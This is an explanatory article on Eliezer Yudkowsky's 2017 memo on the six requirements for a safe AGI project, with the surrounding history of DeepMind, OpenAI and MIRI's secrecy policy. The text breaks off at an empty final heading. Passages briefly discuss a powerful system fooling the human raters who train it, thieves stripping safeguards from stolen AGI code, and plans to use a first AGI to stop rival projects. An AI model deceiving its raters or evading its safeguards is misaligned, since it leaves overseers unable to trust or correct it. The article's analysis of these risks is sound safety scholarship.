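# Yudkowsky's "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects"

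## Where the memo came from and the plan it served, 2015 to 2017

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* is a memo that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017 about the kind of organisation that could safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI able to do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, including science and engineering. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research non-profit in Berkeley, California, and has argued for longer than almost anyone that AGI could wipe out humanity. In those years MIRI worked on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The memo records his views in 2017, and MIRI released it in 2022 with light edits.

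Yudkowsky had been complaining to people that “there is no good guy group in AGI”. He meant literally that a researcher who wanted to work on AGI for the common good had no project to join, nor even one that was close to joinable. An AI researcher then asked him to list the qualities of a “good project” and describe minimal, adequate and good performance on each. The memo, his informal reply, lists six requirements, including who controls the AI and whether the project can keep its research secret and stay ahead of its rivals.

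### DeepMind's lead and OpenAI's openness

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, was the strongest candidate to build AGI in the mid-2010s. According to *Ego, Fear and Money*, a 2023 New York Times article, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer.

Hassabis's idea for handling the danger, according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, was to have an elite band of scientists work only on safe superintelligence in a secluded research centre. The book is quoted in a 2026 review on the discussion site LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar account in 2025, which Windows Central reported. He said Hassabis's plan was to get to AGI first and then use the lead to work on safety.

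Lead time here is how long competitors would need to match what the leading project can already do. A project with a two-year lead can stop for a year to check its work and still be first. If it had only a three-month lead, a rival would overtake it during that year, perhaps one that did no checking at all.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in commitments from funders who included Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In its founding statement, *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be “as broadly and evenly distributed as possible”, that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and that it would share any patents with the world. Altman went further in a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether that would also empower a Dr. Evil,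 Altman answered that most humans are good and that a great many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He was more worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted this exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and made what became the best-known objection to openness. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but if Dr. Good publishes as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on before the testing is done. Alexander granted that openness helps keep the owner of the only AI from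 gathering too much power. He argued that OpenAI's approach makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but that if it improves suddenly and is hard to control, openness lets the most careless person set the pace.

Yudkowsky expected AGI to be hard to control, and in the memo he harshly criticizes Musk. Yudkowsky believed Hassabis had been trying to build up an adequate lead before Musk wrecked the attempt and started “an openness fad and an arms race, and probably got us all killed”.

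Yudkowsky was right about what OpenAI's founders said publicly about openness, but only partly right about what they intended. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages that came out years later, many of them through Musk's lawsuit. In June 2015 Altman was already proposing an ongoing conversation about what to open-source and what to hold back. In November he suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, which Musk forwarded to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Yudkowsky could not have known about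 this exchange when he wrote that Musk had apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI.

The emails better support his claim about a race. When Altman first wrote to Musk on the subject, in May 2015, one reason he gave for acting was that someone other than Google should develop AI first. By February 2016 Musk was urging higher pay for recruits because otherwise “we will get whipped by Deepmind”. Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind's comfortable lead had allowed it to take its time, so a credible competitor made DeepMind itself more dangerous, however dangerous one thought it already was. Musk said in a 2026 interview that founding OpenAI had helped to accelerate AI, which he had not intended.

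It is less clear that OpenAI *started* the race. After speaking to people in the field, Alexander had the impression that competition was already heating up, and that OpenAI looked like an act of desperation by people who feared being overtaken. The single safe project also had a problem unrelated to openness, because a long lead reassures only people who trust whoever runs the project. By Kokotajlo's account, Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared that Hassabis would use AGI to make himself a dictator. Yudkowsky's memo is largely an attempt to say what would earn that trust.

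### Reasoning backwards from a good future

On 1 December 2017, within weeks of the memo, MIRI (2017) published its view of how the arrival of AGI might go well in a post called *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*. MIRI worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have brought that about, until it reached something people could do today.

MIRI's plan started from the goal of a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought people could say very little with confidence about what such a future looks like, and would make catastrophic mistakes if they rushed to lock in an answer. Yudkowsky's long-run goal was for AI to act on what he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. But that was a project for later, because humanity would first need a stable period in which to improve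 its judgement and solve alignment for fully autonomous systems.

There can be no such period while any of several AGI projects might cause a catastrophe. MIRI therefore planned to end what it called the acute risk period first, and thought this would require some new risk-mitigating technology. Researchers in the field call the decisive step a pivotal act, which here means using the first aligned AGI to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe with AGI. The rest of the plan depends on this step, but it is also the vaguest, because MIRI wrote that several plausible future technologies could do the job and named none of them.

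The plan relied on AGI because MIRI expected it to arrive before any other means of ending the danger. MIRI had in mind a deliberately limited kind. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, defines this kind as an AGI that carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The alternative is a “Sovereign”, which acts on its own to pursue long-term goals. A task-directed AGI can check with its user before and during a task, provided it notices that the order is ambiguous. MIRI thought that if early AGI could be safe at all, such a system could automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, enough to end the risk period.

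Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that the limited system is the easier one to align. In the discussion under the memo's 2022 posting on LessWrong, she used the example of telling an AI to “put a strawberry on a plate” without undesirable side effects. She argued that “undesirable side effects” involves a great deal of hidden complexity, whereas “the utility function of a given agent” (a mathematical statement of what the agent wants) is a natural concept that probably has a short description. Extrapolating what people want might therefore be simpler than the strawberry task. Yudkowsky replied that humans have no known utility function. He said developers would have to learn human preferences from data gathered while the AI was still weak enough to be safe, then apply them to options far outside that data, using human raters whom a powerful system could fool. He judged this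 much harder than training a system to accept correction. Kosoy's argument is about how compactly the goal can be stated, but for systems that learn from human ratings, the more pressing difficulty is the one Yudkowsky raised, which is how to get the goal into the machine.

MIRI also wanted the first aligned AGI to be "minimal", with no more capability than it would need to end the acute risk period, since every added capability is one more thing to align and brings new points of failure. Some readers took this as permission to do the bare minimum of alignment work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. He said developers should make alignment their top priority and both over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities down. The system should still fail safely if it turned out much smarter than they intended.

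The builder of this minimal system would have to be what MIRI called an operationally adequate project, with a lead long enough to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI gave the criteria for such a project in one sentence, said it believed no existing project met them all, and promised to say more. Yudkowsky's memo is the fuller account, but the public did not see it for more than four years. In it, he also explained that the lead matters because he expected a period of at least a year in which the leading project could not yet trust its AGI with even a minimal pivotal act, while anyone who had the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

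### Knowing what the system is doing

Extra time helps developers little if they do not understand what they have built. MIRI wanted them to know which problems each part of the system was working on and how the parts interacted. It also wanted them to write down every basic assumption behind their belief that the system was safe, check each one, and refuse any modification that made the system harder to account for. MIRI borrowed this standard from computer security, along with security expert Bruce Schneier's term "security mindset".

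Yudkowsky explained the term that same November in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). In one example, a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of these make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may well find one. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to the attacker *searching* for the rare failure, and a powerful AI could do such searching without anyone having meant it to.

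His example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so she hides it in a protected part of the disk, or encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and a thief might trick it into doing that. Hiding seven keys hardly helps, because whatever trick exposes the first two will probably expose the rest. A programmer with security mindset doesn't like having to assume that nobody can read the file. She stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can compute from the password but cannot turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer scrambles what he types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the whole file still doesn't have a working password. She also protects the disk, as a second line of defence.

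Yudkowsky applied the same habit to an AGI that improves itself overnight, unsupervised. When someone told him that such a system was unlikely to gain power that fast, he answered that the designer should not have to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set amount until a programmer has approved the change, which works whether the jump takes a month or a millisecond. It should also wait for an operator's approval before using a new capability, so that safety doesn't depend on the operator objecting in time. The comparison with passwords is limited, because cryptographers had one-way functions, while an AGI designer who has spotted a dangerous assumption may have no equivalent tool for removing it.

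The last step in MIRI's reasoning was that researchers would have to steer towards understandable AGI designs early on. MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most other kinds after the fact without delays of several years, and few projects would keep their lead for that long. MIRI's own work, largely mathematical research on reasoning and decision-making, was aimed at this problem, and it planned to share what it learned with the leading developers.

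MIRI was not trying to build AGI itself. It assumed that somebody would, perhaps a small Silicon Valley startup or a large multinational collaboration, and its best hope was that the developer would be a kind of organisation that did not yet exist. At least two readers mistook the steps for MIRI's own organisational plan, and Bensinger explained that they described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen in the world if things went well. MIRI also had modest means, spending roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and hoping to hire about ten research staff over the next two years.

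## The six requirements and how each is graded

Yudkowsky listed six things that such an organisation would need: trustworthy command, closure, operational security (opsec), a commitment to the common good, alignment mindset, and enough resources to stay ahead. He normally sorts projects into adequate and not adequate, but to answer the researcher's question he used three main grades, from lowest to highest: "token", "improving" (which he still counts as inadequate), and "adequate". He added an "excellent" grade for command, opsec and resources, and an "unrealistic" grade for resources.

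In the table, a silo is a group inside an organisation that keeps its information from everyone outside the group.

| Requirement | Token | Improving | Adequate | Beyond adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | People who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI do not hold power | A contract gives an alignment-aware silo control of the AI, instead of the board | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands the danger | Excellent: no local authority might undo the safety measures |
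| Closure | Staff tolerate secrecy, at some personal cost to those who practise it | A silo works with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with closure, and only those who need information get it | None |
| Opsec | Random people cannot wander through the building | "Your little brother" cannot steal the code | A major government could not steal it unnoticed without a non-routine effort | Excellent: military-grade security |
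| Common good commitment | Leaders do not praise dictatorship, and talk vaguely about sharing | Leaders openly favour a good future for everyone | Leaders commit to something like CEV and practise moral humility | None |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI will not simply obey them | Safety research is neither obvious nor wrong | Someone with full security mindset runs the technical work | None |
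| Resources | The project can credibly attract donors and researchers | It rivals the almost-biggest laboratories | It has a two-year lead on anyone else | Excellent: one recognised Good Project. Unrealistic: one global project |

### Trustworthy command

Trustworthy command means that people who understand how hard and dangerous alignment is have both legal and practical control of the AI. The practical side matters because formal power can mislead. Musk was only one member of OpenAI's board, but Yudkowsky reasoned that if he could sway a majority, OpenAI failed even the token grade. (Musk left the board in February 2018.)

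His other example was Larry Page, co-founder of Google, which owned DeepMind. By Yudkowsky's account, Page rightly believed that mistreating sentient beings because they were made of silicon would be wrong. But Page also expected AGI to be friendly automatically, and someone who expects that is liable to see alignment work as an attempt to keep AI "chained up".

A contract that takes control away from the board is graded only "improving", presumably because a hostile board could still fight it. For "adequate", the board must understand the danger well enough not to object if the technical leaders stand ready to erase the disks should the board suddenly decide to open-source the AI. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Bensinger put this more strongly, writing that non-technical leaders can't interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project.

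That leaves the government of the project's host country. For "excellent" command, Yudkowsky imagined the government of Iceland suddenly understanding the situation and protecting a project. He thought that every step he could think of in that direction would make things worse because of the mindset it would promote. In a 2021 discussion that MIRI published, he described such a mindset more specifically, imagining opportunistic officials using public fear of AI to argue that their own government should get AGI first.

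### Closure and opsec

Closure is a project's ability to keep its code, designs and ideas from getting out by default. It concerns the project's own staff, while opsec protects against thieves.

Under token closure, a researcher can keep an obviously dangerous discovery to herself, but somebody always tells her that another group will publish it in six months anyway, and suspects her of hubris for thinking otherwise. Under improving closure, her colleagues no longer see her caution as boasting or as an excuse not to write papers. In the discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky said this social pressure matters so much because researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing. He argued that each step from an internal result to a paper, then to released code and a released model, brings AGI closer for everyone. He wanted companies to promote people for results that nobody outside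 the company would ever see.

Opsec is graded "improving" if the project uses encryption and non-disclosure agreements for people in the silo. An "adequate" project screens everyone the way a government does for a security clearance, and runs the AGI in a guarded server room with no outside connection instead of on rented Amazon servers.

Yudkowsky set these strict standards for a period he expected to last a year or more, when the project could not yet trust its own AGI but a thief could run it without safeguards. He thought that if the code got out during that time, destruction would follow automatically.

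He thought the world's odds would be little better if only a few governments got the code, because at least one would probably reason badly about alignment and each would fear the others. In the later discussion he imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all stealing a copy. China and Russia sensibly leave it alone, but France passes it to three French companies, and everybody dies. The risk grows with the number of holders. For example, if each holder is 80 per cent likely to leave the code alone, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them do so is 41 per cent with four holders and 11 per cent with ten.

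A leak of ideas would be slower but could end the same way. Yudkowsky estimated that a rival who learned the key ideas and architectural lessons of a successful project could build a dangerous, unalignable AGI with 10 per cent of the labour, and in less time. He didn't explain how he reached this figure, but copying would take less work because the rival would skip both the dead ends and the alignment.

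This is also why he wanted projects to close early. In MIRI's transcript, he predicts that if a company waits until AGI is obviously months away, nearly all the prerequisites will already be public and somebody else will need only three more months. He also thought that keeping ideas inside the company was not enough. If 150 people know them, he argued, some will discuss them over a beer with outsiders present, and others may copy everything once the situation visibly falls apart.

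The "adequate" grade for opsec looks too weak for the threat Yudkowsky described. A project can earn it and still be vulnerable to theft by a government that makes a non-routine effort, and a government would make that effort to get an AGI that could decide the fate of the world. Military-grade security might prevent the theft, but Yudkowsky thought that seeking such security would probably backfire, because he saw little prospect that any organization able to deploy that much force would have trustworthy command or a commitment to the common good.

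Readers of the 2022 posting also found gaps in how the requirements deal with people. Ofer pointed out that researchers can quit and take what they have learned to a competitor, however good the project's closure and opsec are. Raemon noticed that neither closure nor opsec covers how to teach people to keep secrets or check that they can. In reply, lc said that government clearances mainly serve to screen out likely spies, and suggested a test in which the project promises Paul in section A a bonus if he can get siloed information out of someone in section B, with the best result being that section B reports him.

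### Common good commitment

At the token grade, leaders refrain from saying that dictatorship is great as long as they get to be the dictator, and the project does not answer directly to Trump or Putin. At the improving grade, they want to be nice to people and eventually build "a nice intergalactic civilization", and they would release a cancer cure if they had one and were able to. At the adequate grade, they are committed to something like CEV in the long run, and until then they refrain from doing many things that seem to them like good ideas. Yudkowsky thought that if Google or Facebook had consistently shown this sort of humility, they would have worried much earlier about social media degrading people's thinking.

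Yudkowsky asked engineers for their position on intergalactic civilisation because he expected whoever ran the first aligned AGI to hold a lasting veto over every later use of the technology.

Yudkowsky expected the first task-directed AGI to remain far weaker than a superintelligence, because its designers would have given up capability to keep it transparent and tightly limited its ability to modify itself. It could not defend anyone against a superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop one from arising. It also could not watch other AGI projects discreetly while leaving them free to do useful work. Even with constant supervision, the operators would barely be able to keep their own system safe, and any other project would need equally heavy monitoring. If they wanted AGI to do another task, running it on their existing system would be simpler and safer. He thought that even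 if AGI spread under tight monitoring, some central authority would still need the power to forbid dangerous uses.

That authority could also forbid good uses. Enhancing human intelligence, uploading human minds into computers and building a better AGI to carry out CEV would all need its permission. If it refused, humanity could permanently lose most of what the future might have held. Yudkowsky imagined a universe where 99.9 per cent of sapient beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth decided or voted that emulated minds weren't real people. He thought this plausibly much worse than a universe in which AI had destroyed humanity. He rejected any democratic defence of it, since almost none of those beings would have a vote.

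In a comment on the post, Mitchell Porter objected that this was a plan to take over the world and then decide how to use the power. He doubted that a handful of people could hold such a monopoly without using it for other things, and wanted researchers to work out CEV before AGI arrives and spread the knowledge widely. Bensinger agreed that the moral hazards were serious. But he expected CEV to need decades of experience with working AGI, and said something had to keep humanity alive in the meantime. He added that the operators could also use that time to debate the next step with the rest of the world.

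The commanders could, but none of the six requirements obliges them to. Yudkowsky relied on their character here, yet in a project that earned his "excellent" grade for command, no local authority could overrule them any longer. If people misjudge the commanders, there may be nobody left who can correct the mistake.

### Alignment mindset

Alignment mindset requires someone with real technical authority over the project to have both a security mindset and a deep understanding of how an AI thinks. MIRI's public one-sentence list had seven items because MIRI counted the priority given to alignment work separately.

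A project earns the token grade by hiring people who are at least pretending to do technical work on alignment, rather than ethicists who discuss trolley problems. At "improving", the leaders have ordinary paranoia about AI and expect alignment to take some extra effort. At "adequate", they have realised that building an AGI is mostly about aligning it, and everyone expects this to be terribly hard. They aim for a minimal AGI and keep checking whether the assumptions behind its safety are true.

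A dialogue that MIRI published gives an example of how an assumption can fail when nobody checks it. Companies sent email from addresses at donotreply.com and assumed that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies. Some contained bank details, and others had information about military bases in Iraq.

Yudkowsky wanted the person with this mindset to have effectively unlimited political capital in the organisation. He explained why in a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, about a company building drones that buy and sell goods. Its investors might appoint a security adviser, but she would have to win an argument every time she wanted something inconvenient, and she would run out of goodwill long before all the problems were fixed. The character who works in computer security says that such a person needs at least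 the standing of a co-founder. Written instructions could not replace this person, because Yudkowsky expected some of the deep ideas in any alignment scheme to turn out wrong or missing, and somebody would have to notice in time and invent new ones.

It is hard to find such a person without already being one. Paul Graham (2004), in *Great Hackers*, called this the design paradox. He argued that American cars were ugly because people with bad taste ran the companies. They could not fix this by hiring a great designer, because they could not recognise one from a portfolio or rely on awards, which depend largely on fashion and schmoozing. Yudkowsky's security expert says that Samsung cannot hire another Steve Jobs because it would end up with someone who was good at pretending to be him. Similarly, leaders with only ordinary paranoia may be unable to recognise anything deeper, and leaders without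 even that cannot tell useful paranoia from empty talk about risk. Yudkowsky concluded that persuading one more rich person or government to start an AGI project will, by default, produce a project without alignment mindset.

He then wrote that getting it "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", who was MIRI's executive director. This is the list's greatest weakness as a tool for judging projects. By Yudkowsky's own argument, a reader who lacks the skill cannot tell whether Yudkowsky has it, so the reader can only take his word, and someone without the skill could make the same claim.

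There may be ways to learn whom to trust. Graham thought programmers can judge one another by working together on hard problems. One commenter under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* described a medical equipment company that made one of its own developers head of security, paid for his training and sent him to hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants and hire real experts. At another company that tried this, the security staff got fed up with their lack of influence and left. These are only anecdotes, and a company can survive a break-in and learn from it, which may not be possible with an AGI failure. Still, Yudkowsky advised anyone trying to start without him to talk to a brilliant computer security researcher before a brilliant machine learning researcher.

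He made a partial exception for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the only other person he had seen attempt what he considered deep work on the whole problem. He liked the idea of exact human imitation in Christiano's scheme, because a perfect copy of a decent person would be as decent as the original. But he thought the scheme would need orders of magnitude too many resources and was circular, since an AI able to imitate a person perfectly would already be powerful enough to need aligning. He would not rule out a project with Christiano in technical command, because he hoped Christiano could follow someone else's security analysis and would take a broken assumption seriously even if it came from outside his own approach.

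### Resources and mergers

Yudkowsky was inconsistent about how far ahead a project must be. His summary of the six requirements asks for a lead of a year or more over less cautious projects, but the "adequate" grade requires a two-year lead over everyone else. A project that can reach an unusual goal a year ahead of the general field is graded only "improving".

A two-year lead fits his other views better. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the expert estimates that a careful project on new ground takes at least two years or 50 per cent longer, whichever is less, than a careless one with the same tools, and calls this a very optimistic minimum. If the careless project needs three years, the careful one needs at least four and a half. A two-year lead always covers that minimum difference, but a one-year lead covers it only if the careless project would take two years or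 less.

Yudkowsky guessed that the US National Security Agency could reach "improving" on resources if it started immediately. lc, a commenter on the post, doubted it. The agency's leaders can tell whether someone has tapped a phone line, but lc, who barely knew how to use standard machine learning software, expected to be able to convince them that floundering was groundbreaking research. This is Graham's paradox again, and it suggests that money and staff don't give a project a lead unless someone in charge can judge the work.

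A project could also get ahead by merging with a rival, but Yudkowsky thought the merged project would have the lower of the two projects' grades for closure, and much the same for the other requirements. For example, if a project with adequate closure merges with one with improving closure, the result has improving closure.

A merger can lower a project's closure and opsec while increasing its resources. Suppose a project called Larch has 40 people, all screened, and is "adequate" on closure and opsec. A second project, Cedar, has 400 people, a small silo and some non-disclosure agreements, so it is "improving" on both. Larch is three months ahead of Cedar, which is 21 months ahead of everyone else. If they merge, 400 of the 440 people have never passed Larch's screening, and the Larch team becomes a silo inside an open organisation, so closure and opsec both fall to "improving". But the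 merged project has both teams' researchers and computers, and its nearest rival is two years behind, whereas Larch's was three months behind.

This conflict comes from the list itself, because Yudkowsky named merging with DeepMind as one way to get an adequate lead. Larch could avoid the problem by taking only the Cedar staff who first pass screening, but it would have to turn away some of the people it wanted.

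The second-highest grade for resources, "excellent", means a single Good Project that good people join and that a substantial part of the research community thinks it unwise to compete with. The highest, "unrealistic", means one global Manhattan Project with ten or more extra years to spend on alignment. Yudkowsky warned that failed attempts at the Good Project could create worse competitors, and said that nobody should attempt the global one. He expected it to become an even more dangerous rival, and he feared what the people in command would do with the AGI if its builders managed to align it. He was also wary of attempts at "excellent" command and opsec, and "adequate" is the highest grade he thought it wise to aim for. Raemon, recommending the memo to LessWrong readers, asked for more work on which improvements are achievable.

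### DeepMind and OpenAI in 2017

Judging from outside, Yudkowsky found neither company close to adequate. DeepMind was the obvious candidate on resources because it had many excellent researchers and tools it had not shared. If it also created a silo with good operational security, trustworthy command and, somehow, alignment mindset, he wrote, "we would start to leave the floor of the logistic success curve", and he guessed that it might then be possible to save the world.

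Yudkowsky meant that improvements multiply the odds of success, so the same improvement raises the chance of success far more for a project that already has a real chance. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, good advice makes the drone company five times likelier to succeed, but its odds of failure only fall from 1,000,000 to 1 to 200,000 to 1, so its chance of success is still practically zero. The same fivefold improvement in odds would take a project from a 15 per cent chance to 47 per cent. He placed both companies in the flat part of the curve for alignment mindset.

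Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was further behind than DeepMind in several respects. OpenAI's safety research was significantly better, but as far as he knew, none of it applied to serious AGI. He thought both companies also had a long way to go on commitment to the common good. He considered this easier to fix, but not by publishing a mission statement or balancing humble leaders against others who weren't. If he had a lot of money and wanted to make OpenAI a serious contender, he would probably start by founding a separate organisation with the researchers who could pass screening.

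## MIRI's own secrecy, from 2017 to the memo's release in 2022

MIRI tried doing research in secret, although it was not building an AGI. It started a new research programme in 2017, the year of the memo, and on 22 November 2018 it announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI (2018) called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares published the announcement under his own name, though several colleagues helped write it.

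AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers on an open website before review. Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme response it had seen to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work.

### What MIRI was working on, and why it stopped publishing

MIRI described its aim as "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares used infinity as an example. At ten, he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. By 20 he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could simply learn. He thought AI researchers, himself included, were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at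 a task.

The new programme looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training neural networks by adjusting them in many small steps. MIRI wanted a replacement that people could understand and align from the start. It wrote software to test its ideas, but it didn't expect to compete with ordinary machine learning, or even to sort pictures of cats any time soon. It published these general themes but withheld the technical details.

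MIRI kept its research private partly for speed. It thought it was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas takes time. Soares compared the work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of observations about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines of mathematics. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for Maxwell's equations. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what the research was for, so Soares doubted that they were losing much from the secrecy. He also expected researchers to concentrate better if they stopped worrying about how their work looked to others, though he considered this a minor benefit.

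Soares put more weight on secrecy helping researchers think freely. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might also help somebody build more powerful AI, and many of them avoided ideas they hadn't yet checked for this danger. Soares feared that they were avoiding every idea that was only probably safe, which might include most of the deep ones. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported that they could think more freely. This is weak evidence for secrecy, since MIRI (2020) later observed that small research retreats in general produce unusually good conversations, presumably in large part because they are new and short.

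The other main reason for MIRI's secrecy was the danger that its research might speed up AI. Soares could not tell whether a successful theory of alignment would do so, and he used two pieces of mathematics to explain why.

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, and the errors can grow larger than the user assumes. Interval arithmetic uses a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, given a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it calculates that the square root lies between about 1.97 and 2.03. This guarantees a limit on the error but doesn't make calculations faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, because nobody could use them to build more powerful AI.

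Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it cannot recognise a cat by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If MIRI's insights were like this, publishing them might help people build dangerous AI by a route nobody had foreseen. Soares thought it very difficult to predict which kind an insight would turn out to be, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

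This argument is too broad, because it would justify withholding almost any deep idea for as long as its consequences remain unclear. Soares accepted that the findings would have to come out eventually to be useful. He expected MIRI to get better at deciding what to share, but granted that waiting would leave others less time to build on the work and make it more likely that someone would waste effort rediscovering it.

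He also pointed out that the danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, because a new theory would hardly have time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

In his memo, Yudkowsky also worries about leaked insights, but in a different situation. The project he describes has an AGI or is trying to build one, and closure protects its lead over rivals who would skip the safety work. MIRI had no such lead and was mainly protecting early theory, which could do harm only if other people developed it, probably over many years. But Soares did use some of the memo's criteria when he said MIRI might share unfinished work with a project that had a commitment to the common good, an adequate security mindset and a strong interest in deconfusion.

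### What outsiders lost

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, reduce the scientific feedback it received, and limit how much it could help other alignment researchers. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and was happy to leave outreach to others, and it expected the policy to speed up its research overall.

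Readers discussed the drawbacks of MIRI's secrecy policy in the comments on Bensinger's LessWrong post *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). Ben Pace found the policy sensible for a group that cared only about research progress, but very bad for building a field of alignment researchers. TurnTrout, who hoped to write a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights. Donald Hobson worried about future recruits, who might spend years reading MIRI's work before they applied. He suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident that they were safe.

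John_Maxwell saw some value in duplication. He passed on an account of NASA having three teams each write a program from the same specification, then letting the programs vote, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Separate alignment teams are similarly unlikely to overlook the same fatal flaw. But the teams can catch one another's mistakes only if they eventually compare their work, and MIRI had made no promise about when it would.

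### The programme fails

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results. Soares wrote in MIRI's 2020 update that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on it. They lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how far off they thought AGI might be. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments.

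Soares did not list secrecy as a cause, but it could have made bad execution or a flawed theory harder to notice. The 2018 discussion suggests what criticism MIRI might have received, although readers knew only the general themes. Charlie Steiner doubted that any replacement for neural networks could be simple, because a model that recognises cats has to be complicated however one builds it. John_Maxwell thought MIRI was mixing up two meanings of "optimization": finding the best value of a mathematical function, and an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. MIRI's researchers may have had good answers to both. If they had published more, they would probably have received more criticism, some of it about the actual work.

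On the other hand, if the problem was too hard, openness would not have saved the project. MIRI had called it "blue sky" research from the start, and such research often fails even when done openly. Nobody ran the same programme openly, so there is no way to check whether secrecy sped up the work as MIRI had expected. The work went too slowly for Soares, but it might have gone even more slowly if his staff had also been writing papers. Outsiders also can't tell whether the policy kept anything dangerous from getting out, because MIRI described the work in very little detail when it gave up on it.

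### Forecasts with secret reasons

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, objected to another use of secrecy. In a 2019 essay she argued that many people had an incentive to say AGI was near whether or not it was, and that nobody else could check their reasons when they kept them secret.

Some commenters replied that the reasons themselves might be dangerous to share. Someone who expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would fit together well can't explain this without encouraging others to try it. Even a strategy can reveal secret information. One commenter recalled that the official case for the US Space Shuttle didn't make sense, so the Soviets inferred that it had a secret use and built a copy. There was no secret use, but if there had been one, the Soviets might well have worked it out.

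Another commenter suggested that a forecaster could publish her probabilities and say how much of her view depended on reasons she would not share. Someone both sides trusted could also hear those reasons in private. Either would help by letting outsiders decide how much to discount the secret part of the forecast, instead of having to accept or reject all of it.

The forecasts have held up better than Taylor expected. She later recalled that in early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI would arrive in five to 15 years, or between 2022 and 2032. Soares remembered her arguing that it would not arrive in their lifetimes. He had replied that such a confident claim needs its own evidence, and that the missing insights might already be in print. The early end of the 2017 range has passed, but AI has advanced so quickly that the late end no longer looks far-fetched.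 One of the sceptics in the 2019 discussion admitted six years later to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact.

Taylor was still right about the secrecy. A forecaster can be right for bad reasons, and people deciding in 2019 whether to believe a forecast that AGI was near could not examine the reasons that were kept secret.

### Secrecy between colleagues

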